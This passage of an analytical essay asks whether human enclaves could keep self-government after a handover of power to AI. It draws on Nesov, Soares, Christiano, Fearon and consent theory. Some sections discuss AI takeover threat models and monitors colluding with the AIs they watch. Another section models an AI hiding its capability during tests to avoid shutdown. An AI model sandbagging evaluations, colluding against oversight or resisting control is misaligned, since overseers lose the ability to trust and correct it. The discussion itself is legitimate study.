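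If outsiders wanted almost nothing that the enclave made, its residents could buy very little from outside and would go on trading with one another. Loans could only postpone payment for imports. An enclave that received no gifts and sold no land would therefore need less self-restraint to keep its own economy than one might expect. Gifts or land sales could destroy that economy. Free bread, for example, would put the bakers out of work, and land sales would pay for imports until the land ran out.

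Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities could become unaffordable even as entertainment became almost free. If a household spent a fifth of its income on food and energy, and their prices rose more than fivefold while its income stayed the same, it could no longer buy the same amounts. American solar developers already often offer farmers several times what the land would rent for as cropland. If outsiders could buy the enclave's land and electricity, its farmers could soon be unable to afford either.

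The enclave could protect itself by banning energy exports and the sale or lease of land to outsiders, so that prices inside depended on what residents could pay. Voters would then face pressure to lift the ban, because leasing a hundredth of the territory might bring in more than the whole economy earned. A government living on that rent would again need its people less. The ban would probably last only if the enclave's constitution made it much harder to change than an ordinary law.

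### Surviving without power

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argues that if companies build AGI soon on their present course, humanity as a whole will probably survive and live comfortably but be powerless, with only a sliver of the universe's resources and no prospect of gaining more.

Nesov's argument starts from how humans treat animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something from them, and species die out when preserving them is costly or hard to coordinate. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. Like Paul Christiano, Nesov thinks that a slight concern for humans would then be enough to save them, and that training on human writing might produce it. He compares it to the reluctance most people would feel to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out. Humans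 would still lose nearly everything they might have become, because matter is finite and having only a small share of it would limit how far their minds could grow and how long their civilization could last.

One commenter on the forum objected that Nesov's claim relies on too delicate a balance, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power with them. Another pointed to humanity's record with indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AIs trained on human data would behave better. Nesov replied that his claim has to assume AIs have some minimal concern for humans. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the most pessimistic view, that humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources.

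Nesov also admitted that a stingy superintelligence could let the people now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He would still count this as preserving the future of humanity, which by his definition need not include biological humans. Dissenters would count it as their own destruction, so his forecast is less reassuring for them than it first appears. But the loss that troubles him most, that of the resources to become superintelligent, would matter little to the many dissenters who want to stay as they are.

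Nesov doubts that life under a superintelligence must be coercive, since people obey the laws of physics exactly and physics doesn't coerce anyone. Pettit's work suggests a reply, which is that physics has no will, while an outside power could change its mind at any time. But Pettit also thinks citizens can accept an unwelcome decision as tough luck when it comes from rules they have all agreed to impose on the government and no hostile or partial will lies behind it. An outside power that applied a few fixed limits, which the dissenters had helped to write and could check for themselves, would be easier to live beside than one that judged each case on its merits, even if its judgment was excellent.

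### Which powers could it keep?

The table assumes that the outside power is well disposed and that the dissenters negotiated their terms before the handover.

| Power | Could the enclave keep it? | What residents would decide | What they would share or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Mostly | Crime, property, family life, schools and taxes | The last word on killing, torture, slavery and preventing people from leaving |
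| Borders | Mostly | Who may enter, settle and hold land | Any power to keep people in, control over satellites overhead, and some quarantine rules |
| Defence | Hardly at all | Policing and protection against ordinary criminals | Any real defence against the outside power, and probably long-range rockets |
| Trade | Partly | Which goods and gifts to accept, and whether to sell land or energy | Control over what outsiders are willing to supply |
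| Research | Partly | Most science, medicine and engineering at today's level | Work on dangerous organisms, and probably on advanced AI |
| Media | Partly | Their own press, schools and arts | Certainty that outside persuasion isn't shaping their opinions |
| Climate | Only jointly | Local pollution and land use | Limits on heat and emissions, which would have to cover the whole planet |

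## Could an enclave be allowed to build its own advanced AI?

Even a friendly outside power would probably forbid an enclave from developing advanced AI, and this could harm the dissenters more than anything else they gave up. Without an AI of comparable ability, they could not defend themselves or tell whether the outside power was keeping its promises, and they would have little to bargain with.

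Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expresses the bargaining problem as a simple condition. In the model, humans and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a fixed stock of resources. Once the AI no longer needs human labour, people can end up better off than they were before AI only if

x < γ

Here x is the share of resources people need to live as well as before, and γ is the damage they could do to the AI if talks failed, as a fraction of what it could produce. If that damage stayed the same while the AI's output doubled ten times, γ would fall to about a thousandth of its original value. Better technology would reduce x too, but not to zero, because people will always need some land, food and energy. An enclave confined to today's technology would therefore gradually lose its leverage, while one with its own AI might keep some.

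But an enclave that could hurt the outside power would also alarm it, and an advanced AI might escape its makers' control. Other enclaves would then have another far stronger neighbour, one that had promised them nothing. The residents would also be in danger from whoever ran the AI. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls something an AI depends on stays well off long after everyone else has come to rely on being cared for. The officials in charge of an enclave's AI could become such a group if the AI took over the work of the army and the tax office.

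### The rival that humans might build

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that an AI would have a reason to kill people even if it had no use for their sunlight. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thought killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt, since they would be trying to defeat the monitoring.

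Paul Christiano replied that this might be true of a weak AI but not of a very powerful one. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much less than one in a billion. His reply is more convincing for a small enclave with fixed borders than for all of humanity. But it reassures only dissenters who would accept supervision, because he did not suggest that the AI would let people build a rival.

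### A promise that nobody can enforce

Dissenters might offer to build an AI for defence and promise never to use it for anything else. A stronger neighbour might refuse even if the promise was sincere, because of a commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides that would both prefer a settlement to a war may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep to it later.

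Fearon's first example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can safely believe the other's promise not to shoot. They can't learn to trust each other through experience either, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed.

His model of preventive war adds a change in power over time. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war is w₁ now and will be w₂ later. Once it is stronger it will demand more, whatever it promised before, because nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining side can see this coming, and in the model it does better to attack now if

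δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is what the war would cost it and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with this one. An enclave with no advanced AI has a w₁ of about zero. If the outside power could destroy it at almost no cost, c would be close to zero too, so almost any later chance of winning would justify an attack. Neither side has to be malicious or mistaken. Fearon points out that the declining side need not even expect an attack, because it is trying to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown.

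Human states have often held back from attacking rivals that were developing powerful weapons. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would go to war over AI either, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and the rival may have nuclear weapons. None of this would restrain a superintelligence beside an enclave, which would know that superintelligence was possible and could probably destroy the enclave's laboratories quickly.

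### One chance in a million

Even a small risk could be enough for the outside power to forbid the project. Suppose it values its whole future at 1, and p is the chance that it would lose that future because of the enclave's AI. It will tolerate the project only if it values the enclave's freedom to build the AI at more than p.

Suppose the outside power values the enclave's survival and freedom together at a hundred-millionth of its future. Sparing the enclave means giving up a billionth of that future or less, so it does so willingly. But if p is one in a million, the expected loss from the AI project is at least a thousand times what the outside power gives up by sparing the enclave, and a hundred times what the enclave is worth to it. It would forbid the project, and if it could not enforce the ban, it would do better to destroy the enclave than to accept the risk.

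The dissenters' survival could therefore depend on the outside power having a reliable way to stop them that takes few resources. Taking Christiano's figures as upper limits, it would use a trillionth of its resources on policing and still face a risk of a billionth. Adding the billionth for sparing the enclave brings the total to about two billionths, well below the hundred-millionth that the enclave is worth to it.

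One in a million may be too high for a project that starts far behind. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites research suggesting that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger is unlikely to overtake the leader. But a risk of one in a billion each year comes to one in a million over a thousand years, and an enclave is supposed to last. Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to be hard to measure and to jump suddenly, so the outside power might base p on the worst case it could not rule out.

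### Four arrangements

An outside power and an enclave could settle the question of advanced AI in several ways between an unrestricted project and the enclave's destruction.

| Arrangement | Security | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A ban with inspection | Removes a strong reason to attack, but leaves the enclave relying on the outside power's word | Residents decide almost everything else, with inspectors at the border and in some workplaces |
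| A cap on capability | Gives the enclave some ability to check promises, but may cause suspicion about hidden abilities | Residents use AI as they like, below a limit they can't raise alone |
| A guardian AI from outside | Stops dangerous AI projects reliably, for as long as the guardian keeps its goal | Depends on how narrow the guardian's task is, since nobody can overrule it |
| Joint development | Gives the enclave a real check only if the outside power can't do without its consent | Each side can veto what the shared AI does |

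### A ban with inspectors

Dissenters would have their own reason to want inspectors. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that when a rival can see a military build-up perfectly, the threat of attack deters the build-up and peace holds. When a build-up could be secret, a rival may attack on ambiguous evidence, and the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. An outside power's attacks would be extremely effective, so an enclave that kept secrets would be in great danger even if it were not building advanced AI.

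The theory's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the Bush administration wrongly believed Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme. Less than two weeks before the invasion, inspectors had told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of one. Inspection therefore protects a country only if the stronger side believes the inspectors.

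Nuclear safeguards are the obvious model for an AI ban. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the state has not diverted the material to other uses. Iran shows how this can break down. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rules that gave inspectors wider access. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

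Before the first attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The agency no longer knows where this uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants but left the attackers knowing less about the uranium. A superintelligence could search an enclave itself after attacking it, so it would have less to lose if the attack ended inspections.

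An AI ban would be easier to police than a nuclear one in some respects. The enclave would have to import its advanced chips, so inspectors could count them at the border and measure how much electricity large computers used. But a finished AI model is a file that someone could smuggle in on a small drive. Better methods would also let people train a dangerous AI on fewer chips, so the permitted number would have to fall over time. Inspectors might begin with data centres and later ask about hospital scanners and home computers.

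### A cap on capability

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, because sudden shifts in power make bargains hard to keep. He means humans limiting AIs, but the same reasoning could apply to an enclave. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength, since this may save it from attack. An AI with capped capabilities could help the enclave's doctors and engineers, and scan satellite images for new industry near the border. It might also check claims made by a much more capable system, as people can often check a proof they could not have found.

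Setting the cap would be difficult. Goldstein argues that there is no obvious compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because a limited right to improve is also a limited shift in power. Testing for compliance would be difficult too, because if inspectors shut down any AI that scores too high, a capable AI has a reason to score badly. In Mohseni's model, it will hide its ability if it would lose less than (1 − η)V by hiding, where V is what it gains by continuing to run and η is the chance that the test catches it. Even if the test caught nine cheats in ten, hiding would be worthwhile for an AI that lost less than a tenth of V by doing it. An AI that shared its makers' values would have the same incentive if it cared about continuing to run, so an AI that hid its ability would not necessarily be hostile.

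Inspectors could avoid some of this by capping chips and electricity instead of test scores. They could also set the limit as a fixed fraction of the outside power's capability, so that the enclave's medicine improved while the danger stayed roughly constant. But the enclave would have to trust what the outside power reported about its own capability.

### A guardian from outside

The most developed plan for a guardian is in the post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* ("fooming" means an AI rapidly improving itself). Anyone alive now could choose to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for a guardian AI that does only what is needed to enforce the ban. Settlers would start on a planet as much like pre-AGI Earth as possible. The galaxy might be so remote that the expansion of space would keep everyone else out, and the settlers might travel there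 in cold sleep.

Unlike Max Tegmark's gatekeeper, this guardian would have a veto only over people who had chosen to live under it. It would not intervene if the settlers were about to kill themselves with engineered diseases, became fascists or ran torture camps. That gives them nearly complete autonomy in everything except AI, but leaves victims inside the galaxy with nobody to ask for help. According to the post, the guardian could be given more duties, such as preventing unwanted deaths or protecting a democratic system, but each one would take people further from a life without AI.

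The guardian would have to stay ahead of the settlers' abilities forever, so it would be a superintelligence with a very narrow job. It would also have to decide what counted as AGI. If it developed other goals, the settlers could not stop it. The post accepts that these AIs would need to resist developing other interests, and argues that anyone who trusts AI enough to let it improve itself should believe it could do so. That is a fair challenge to optimists, but it would do little to reassure dissenters, many of whom would be leaving because they didn't share that trust.

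### Shared control

Under joint development, the enclave and the outside power would together build an AI that could run only with the consent of both. The AI could check that each side kept to the charter, and the enclave would understand it better than a guardian AI it received already built.

The enclave's consent would give it bargaining power only if the outside power needed that consent. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy something from several identical suppliers, they bid the price down until each gets no more than it would without a deal. If the outside power could build the same AI alone, or with another enclave, the enclave could not block it unless the outside power let it. Control of the AI's off-switch would be especially hard to share because, as Goldstein observes, agreeing on an off-switch means agreeing on who will have power later. *War as a Commitment Problem* lists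 bargaining over things that affect future power among the causes of war.

An outside power might still share control to reassure others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper finds this very hard if the adversaries are confident that the United States would want to trample them, and more feasible if they are unsure. An AI civilization with rivals might want to make a similar promise, and giving an enclave a real veto would help show that the promise was sincere.

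Joint development would be most useful before a handover because, as Mohseni argues, the AI will have more power to set the terms of any commitment device people build later. Humans could insist on a checking system as a condition of the deal and give every enclave a copy. The copies would become outdated, but they might still detect obvious breaches, such as factories where the charter allowed none.

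### Who inspects the inspector?

Inspectors can betray an enclave by passing its secrets to an enemy, or by inventing a breach that justifies an attack. Iran accused the IAEA of giving Israel information that helped it bomb Iranian sites. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called this a lie. Even if he was right, a country that suspects its inspectors has a reason to shut them out.

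Since 1991, a joint nuclear agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The arrangement works well for two roughly equal neighbours, since each relies on the other for similar access. Enclaves could inspect one another's chips and power stations in the same way. They would have a strong motive to do it properly, because the outside power might punish all of them for a breach by one.

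Nobody in an enclave could do the same for the outside power. If AIs monitored one another on the dissenters' behalf, the monitors might stop caring about the dissenters. Mohseni models a population in which AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Suppose the AIs that care about humans leave them a tenth of their resources, while monitors catch 40 percent of the uncaring AIs and take half their resources. An uncaring AI then loses 20 percent on average, twice what it saves by giving humans nothing, so caring AIs prevail. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as uncaring AIs spread among them. Once uncaring AIs make up more than half the population, they take over.

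Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Human monitors would meet that condition but would be much worse at the job. If they caught only 5 percent of the uncaring AIs, an uncaring AI would expect to lose 2.5 percent, less than the 10 percent it saved, so uncaring AIs would spread from the start. A rival AI civilization might do better, provided it didn't collude with the AIs it monitored.

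### Would the dissenters want one?

Some people would join an enclave to avoid living under an AI government, and others to avoid AI altogether. The first group might accept an AI that guarded the border and answered to an elected council, but that AI would defeat the second group's purpose in joining. Separate enclaves with different rules could suit both groups, but one reader of *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* feared that humanity would split into millions of galaxies, sorted by how much AI each person wanted, and lose its unity.

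The dissenters' grandchildren might also change their minds. The post suggests that a ban could last 100 or 1,000 years instead of forever, so that people could reconsider when they were better able to decide. But a ban with an end date would recreate Fearon's problem. The outside power would know when the enclave planned to start and would have a reason to act before then, unless it was by then so far ahead that the project no longer worried it.

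A ban that was fair to people who slowly improved themselves would be hard to write. The post asks whether people could add technological parts to their brains until those parts did most of the thinking, or copy a human mind onto a computer. It supports humans becoming vastly more intelligent if they do so slowly and carefully, but doubts that anyone could write the rules in advance and would leave the details to the guardian. An outside power would care about what a mind could do, whatever it was made of, so it would probably treat uploads and powerful implants as AI. A limit on chips would cover both.

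Slow biological change might be easier to allow. If parents chose embryos with a slightly better chance of high intelligence, any large effect would take generations. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational parties can bargain reliably when power shifts gradually, because they can adjust the terms as they go. An enclave and an outside power could therefore agree on a pace of change and review it every generation. Many dissenters might want a stricter limit than the outside power would, since they left to remain unaltered.

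## Would offering a way out make a handover legitimate?

Suppose the dissenters negotiated well and have land, recognized borders, a guarantor and a rule about advanced AI that both sides can live with. A supporter of the handover could then argue that it wrongs nobody:

1. Anyone who could have left and stayed has no complaint.
2. Anyone who left keeps everything they were entitled to.
3. Nobody else has a claim.
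4. So the handover wrongs no one.

The conclusion follows from the three claims because together they cover everyone who might object. The argument is appealing because it would allow a handover without settling whether AI rule would be good, and without unanimous agreement, which 8.3 billion people would never reach. But each claim has to be true of every person it covers, and all three are doubtful.

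### Could the people who stayed have left?

The idea that staying amounts to agreeing is at least as old as Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates is awaiting execution and refuses to escape. Athens let any grown man who disliked its laws take his property to one of its colonies, or anywhere else, so Socrates reasons that a man who stayed had agreed to obey them.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. In Hume's view, the man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard.

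An enclave would give people who refuse a handover somewhere to go, which is a real improvement if the enclave is viable. But Hume thought the truest kind of tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. People alive at a handover would be in nearly the opposite position, because they would have built their lives under a government that then gave its power away.

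In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons sets out five conditions under which silence counts as consent. His model is a company meeting at which the chairman proposes something, asks for objections and hears none. He also imagines a chairman who breaks two of the conditions by telling anyone who objects to signal it by cutting off an arm at the elbow.

| What Simmons requires | A handover on an announced date | A gradual handover |
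|---|---|---|
| People know that someone is asking for their consent | Possible, with worldwide notice | No, because nobody asks |
| They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it | Possible, over several years | No |
| They know when that time ends | Yes | No, because there is no date |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Only if the organizers help people move | Only if an enclave already exists |
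| Objecting does not cost them too much | Depends on what they leave behind | Depends on what they leave behind |

The hardest condition to meet concerns what people lose by objecting. Organizers could pay for travel, housing and language lessons, which would answer Hume's point about the peasant. Simmons allows for such help but doubts that it is enough, because home, family and friends can't be "packed on the boat with one's books and television set". A woman whose husband and sister want to live under the AI government would have to leave them to join an enclave. Putting enclaves where dissenters already live would spare some of them the move, but only where enough of their neighbours agreed.

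The political theorist Joseph Tussman thought that an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a choice involuntary, and that people who say otherwise confuse convenience with necessity. He is right about minor hardships, but his point doesn't extend to losing most of one's family.

Harry Beran, who bases his theory of secession on consent, proposed something much like an enclave, a "dissenters' territory" for people who refused to consent to their state. George Klosko dismisses the idea in a footnote to *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (1991). He thinks it has every drawback of telling people to consent or leave, plus the stigma of living in a place for dissenters. He also objects that Beran describes the territory too briefly for anyone to tell whether people would go there willingly.

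*Consent by Residence* (Stephen Puryear, 2019) gives the best defence of treating residence as consent. Puryear borrows John Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he longs to see. The man can't leave, but he stays willingly, since he would have stayed with the door open. Puryear thinks most citizens of liberal democracies are like this man, and he guesses that fewer than a tenth of Americans would prefer to leave but can't. On his view, a bad exit wrongs only the people who would have used a better one, so anyone who welcomed an AI government would have no complaint about staying, even without an enclave.

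This defence is harder to apply to a handover than to an ordinary state. In another of Puryear's examples, a host announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to help pay for the cleaning, and a guest who stays later owes the money. The host can set that condition because it is his house. The people planning a handover don't own Lisbon, so it isn't clear that they could make living there count as accepting AI rule, and someone might stay only because she loves the city.

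Puryear also makes an exception for people whose wishes come from manipulation that bypasses their reason, such as brainwashing. He thinks few citizens of present democracies have been manipulated in this way. A campaign run by superhumanly persuasive AI systems could do this to many people, who would then insist that they were happy to stay.

Even willing consent can't excuse everything that follows. As Simmons reads him, Locke held that people can't bind themselves to an arbitrary ruler, because they don't have arbitrary power over their own lives to give away. A patient who agrees to an operation can still complain if the surgeon removes the wrong kidney. Someone who chose to stay couldn't complain about living under an AI government as such, but she could complain if it broke the terms she knew about when she chose.

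### Would an enclave be enough of an option?

Joseph Raz thought that people need much more than a single way out. Davradou and Wood (2000) explain in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* that he set three conditions for personal autonomy, or running one's own life: suitable mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options.

Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives two examples of people whose options are inadequate. In one, a man falls into a pit where he has enough to eat but only trivial choices to make. In the other, a woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. An enclave would resemble the pit if the outside power made all the important decisions, and the island if the enclave's residents constantly worried that the outside power was about to attack.

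Raz suggested that people have adequate options if they can use their bodies, senses, imagination, affections and minds throughout their lives. Stephen Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, points out that the Old Order Amish pass this test, although he thinks their community presumably doesn't offer an adequate range of options. An enclave that kept people the way a well-run zoo keeps animals might pass it too.

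Wall argues that whether a person's options are adequate depends partly on the life that person has already chosen. In his example, a man has organized his life around family farming, and market pressure drives family farms out of business. Other jobs exist, but the man can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall calls options like farming in this example "vital".

An enclave would suit the farmer well, but it could not supply everyone's vital options. An astronomer would probably find no large telescopes in a territory of ten million people. Outside it, machines would make every discovery before she could, so she would lose the life she had chosen whether or not she joined the enclave.

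Wall adds that an interest in keeping an option doesn't always give someone a claim on other people to provide it, because the burden on them may be too great. Few people think taxpayers must save every family farm. The burden is a weaker objection after a handover, since a civilization that could spare the whole Earth for less than a billionth of its resources could easily build the astronomer a telescope, though restoring her sense that her discoveries were new would be much harder.

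The enclave would also have to be big enough for everyone who wanted to go. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't, but they are not free as a group. *Coercive Wage Offers* summarizes his argument, which was about workers who could rise out of the working class one at a time. If an enclave had room for ten million people and a billion wanted to go, most of them could not leave.

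### An offer or a threat?

A robber who demands your money or your life gives you a choice, but he is still threatening you. To tell threats from offers, philosophers usually compare what happens if you refuse with a baseline. In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than that, and an offer if it would not.

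Nozick saw that "expected" can mean what usually happens or how people ought to treat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion retells his case of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer by the first standard and a threat by the second. Nozick used whichever baseline the slave would prefer.

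On the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's account, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave them worse off than they morally ought to be, and if they have no reasonable choice except to accept.

Whether an enclave is a generous offer depends on what it is compared with. If a handover is coming whatever anyone does, dissenters can expect to lose human government anyway, so a protected territory is generous. If people have a right not to have a handover imposed on them, the same proposal makes them choose between accepting AI rule and moving, and both options leave them worse off than they ought to be.

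Klosko's test depends on who caused the trouble. A dying patient who promises to obey a hospital's rules in return for treatment is bound by that promise, unless the hospital's own agent infected the patient in order to extract it. By this test, a country that had no part in the handover and opened its territory to dissenters would be making a genuine offer. A company or government that carried out the handover and then proposed an enclave would look more like the hospital whose agent infected the patient.

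Such a company could reply that it never acted in order to extract anyone's consent, because it wanted cures and wealth and thought about dissenters afterwards. Klosko's wording does require that intention, though he suggests interpreting it broadly. The company could also say that a rival would have built the AI if it hadn't. This may be true of every company in a race. But people expect a handover only because of what the companies are doing together, so the companies can't all treat it as an event outside their control.

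The philosopher David Zimmerman gives the example most similar to an enclave. An employer offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than nothing, but the employer has stopped people on the island from building boats. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the islander would have done better without the employer's interference. Lawrence Alexander objects that this reasoning makes nearly every wage offer coercive, since an employer could always have given the workers the factory.

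The encyclopedia's entry suggests that the ban on boats, not the job offer, coerces the islander. The same seems true of an enclave. Offering one wrongs nobody and could spare dissenters a great deal of harm, but it can't turn an imposed handover into something they agreed to. Whether imposing the handover was wrong depends on what people were entitled to beforehand.

### What leaving would cost

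Land and resources are the easier part of that question, because an equal share is at least a defensible measure. Dissenters would also lose their share in deciding what happens to humanity, and no territory could replace that. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argues that the public should decide whether it wants AGI at all, and that the future with AI should be "one that we have consciously chosen together". A resident of an enclave of ten million would have more say over her own surroundings than she could have in a worldwide vote, but no say over anything outside the enclave.

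Supporters of a handover can reply that nobody was ever entitled to such a share. Nobody held a world vote on the steam engine or the atomic bomb. Hume thought that almost every government began in conquest or usurpation. He wrote that even the English revolution of 1688, which many of his contemporaries regarded as government by consent, was decided for nearly ten million people by a majority of seven hundred.

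That people have rarely been asked for their consent doesn't mean they shouldn't have been. Hume himself called consent "surely the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. Later generations could also regulate earlier inventions, and people still vote on factory safety and nuclear treaties. After a full handover, humans could no longer correct the decision in this way.

The right to vote doesn't include a right to win, so dissenters can't insist that humans stay in charge forever, whatever everyone else wants. They have a much better claim to a fair vote before the decision. If they had that vote, lost it and left with a fair share of the world's resources, it would be hard to name anything else they were entitled to except a chance to win the next vote.

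Dissenters could also claim at least the life they would have had without the handover. A person in a small country today can take medicines developed elsewhere and read new novels from a hundred countries. The outside power could send medicines to an enclave, but it could not supply a human literature that billions of people were still adding to.

### People who never had a choice

About 2.4 billion people are under eighteen. Their parents would accept or refuse the offer for them, and if it closed on a single date, the children would be bound by that choice for life. Hume raised a similar objection to the idea that government rests on an original contract. He wrote that the consent of the fathers would then have to bind the children "even to the most remote generations", which republican writers would never accept.

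But Hume also explained why each generation can't found its own government. If each generation replaced the last all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, it could choose its own constitution. Because people die and are born every hour, the young mostly have to fit in with what they find. Supporters of a handover can therefore say that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it. But later generations can usually amend a human constitution, while people born under an AI government could change that government only if the AI let them.

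Klosko adds a limit on the pressure anyone may use. He would let a state withhold some benefits from adults who refuse to consent to it, but not benefits that their children depend on. An outside power that refused medicine to an enclave's children until their parents gave in would break this rule.

The claims of people who don't exist yet are more puzzling, for a reason the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A handover would change who met whom and when, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. So if their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the handover harmed them.

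One answer to Parfit's puzzle is that a person can have a grievance without being worse off. Someone born into slavery has a claim to freedom even if her parents would never have met as free people. If people have a claim to take part in governing themselves, those born under AI rule will have it too. Parfit's puzzle also weakens the common successionist argument that refusing a handover would deprive vast numbers of happy digital minds of existence, because minds that are never created have no complaint.

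Some adults couldn't choose either. People with advanced dementia would depend on whoever decided for them. The Sentinelese, who drive visitors away, would not know that anyone had made an offer, so the offer would not meet even Simmons's requirement of notice. Other people would know about the offer but be unable to leave. Hume mentions a Roman knight who got into trouble for trying to flee to the Parthians, and the old Muscovite law that prohibited travel on pain of death. People in today's dictatorships could be trapped the same way if their rulers accepted the handover and closed the borders. People who can't choose would need trustees with a duty to protect their interests and no stake in the result.

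Animals can't accept or refuse a government, but they can suffer, so their claims concern how others treat them. Humans now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them raised on factory farms. An AI government might end this, or it might cover wild animals' habitat with industry. Dissenters who kept factory farms would be asking for the freedom to keep harming animals that couldn't opt out themselves, so animals' claims don't all favour the dissenters.

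### Could anyone take it back?

Wall distinguishes two ideas of a self-directed life. The first requires only that a person freely chose her life, even if she chose to obey someone else from then on. The second, which Wall prefers, requires her to keep making her own decisions. He illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's view of nineteenth-century Mormon polygamy, in which women freely entered marriages that Mill compared to slavery. Wall accepts that people may bind themselves, as ordinary spouses do, provided they keep enough options afterwards. A world that voted for an irreversible handover would have chosen freely, but it would no longer govern itself.

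A right to return would soften the choice for individuals by letting people who had tried one side of the border move to the other. Leaving an enclave would be easy, but returning would be much harder, because the enclave would have to keep land for latecomers and give up some control over who could enter. Someone who had extended her memory and lived for two hundred years might also need the outside power to undo those changes first, and the mind that remained might hardly be hers. A waiting period before any permanent alteration would protect more people than a promise to reverse it.

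Reversing the whole handover would take much more than letting some people opt out. Most people would have to want it, and they would need a way to measure that support without the AI government steering the result. Enough of them would have to know how to run power grids, courts and armies, although few people would train for work that machines did better. Enclaves might be the last places where people had those skills, which would give cautious people outside a reason to support them. The AI systems would also have to give up control when asked, and nobody could force them to.

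The default would matter too. If AI rule continued until a majority voted to end it, the government would only have to keep its opponents divided to stay in power. If AI rule lapsed every twenty years unless a majority renewed it, the government would have to win a majority each time, though a sufficiently persuasive one probably would.

Reversing the handover could also wrong the AI systems, which might have interests of their own by then, or people who relied on treatments that only those systems could provide. Both problems would grow with time, so the right to reverse would be most useful during a trial period in which humans still had enough power to enforce it.

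### The best case for making the offer

A supporter of the offer can make a good case for it without claiming that a handover wrongs no one. If a handover is going to happen, it is better with an exit than without one, because the people who wanted to leave would be far better off, and the astronomer and the children would be in much the same position either way.

Someone who rejects the whole system of states today has nowhere to go, whereas someone who refuses a handover would have an enclave. In a passage that Puryear quotes, Simmons observes that nobody can live outside every state, and that all states make much the same core demands.

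Simmons would not find this comparison reassuring, because he thinks consent binds only a tiny minority of citizens to their present governments. But most people consider their governments legitimate without having consented to them, so they need a reason to hold a handover to a stricter standard. Their best reason is probably that they can vote a government out.

The offer might even leave everyone better off by their own standards. Enthusiasts would get longer lives and a government they admired, and dissenters would get secure land and neighbours who shared their convictions. This could well be true of dissenters who care mainly about how they and their children live. But others care about what happens to humanity everywhere, and no enclave would satisfy them, just as living in a vegetarian village doesn't satisfy someone who objects to slaughterhouses in the next county.

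Supporters can reply that if such wishes counted, anyone could veto how strangers live. That is a good reply when the wishes concern a stranger's diet or marriage, but it is less convincing when strangers are deciding who will govern the whole planet.

### Preferring one's own kind

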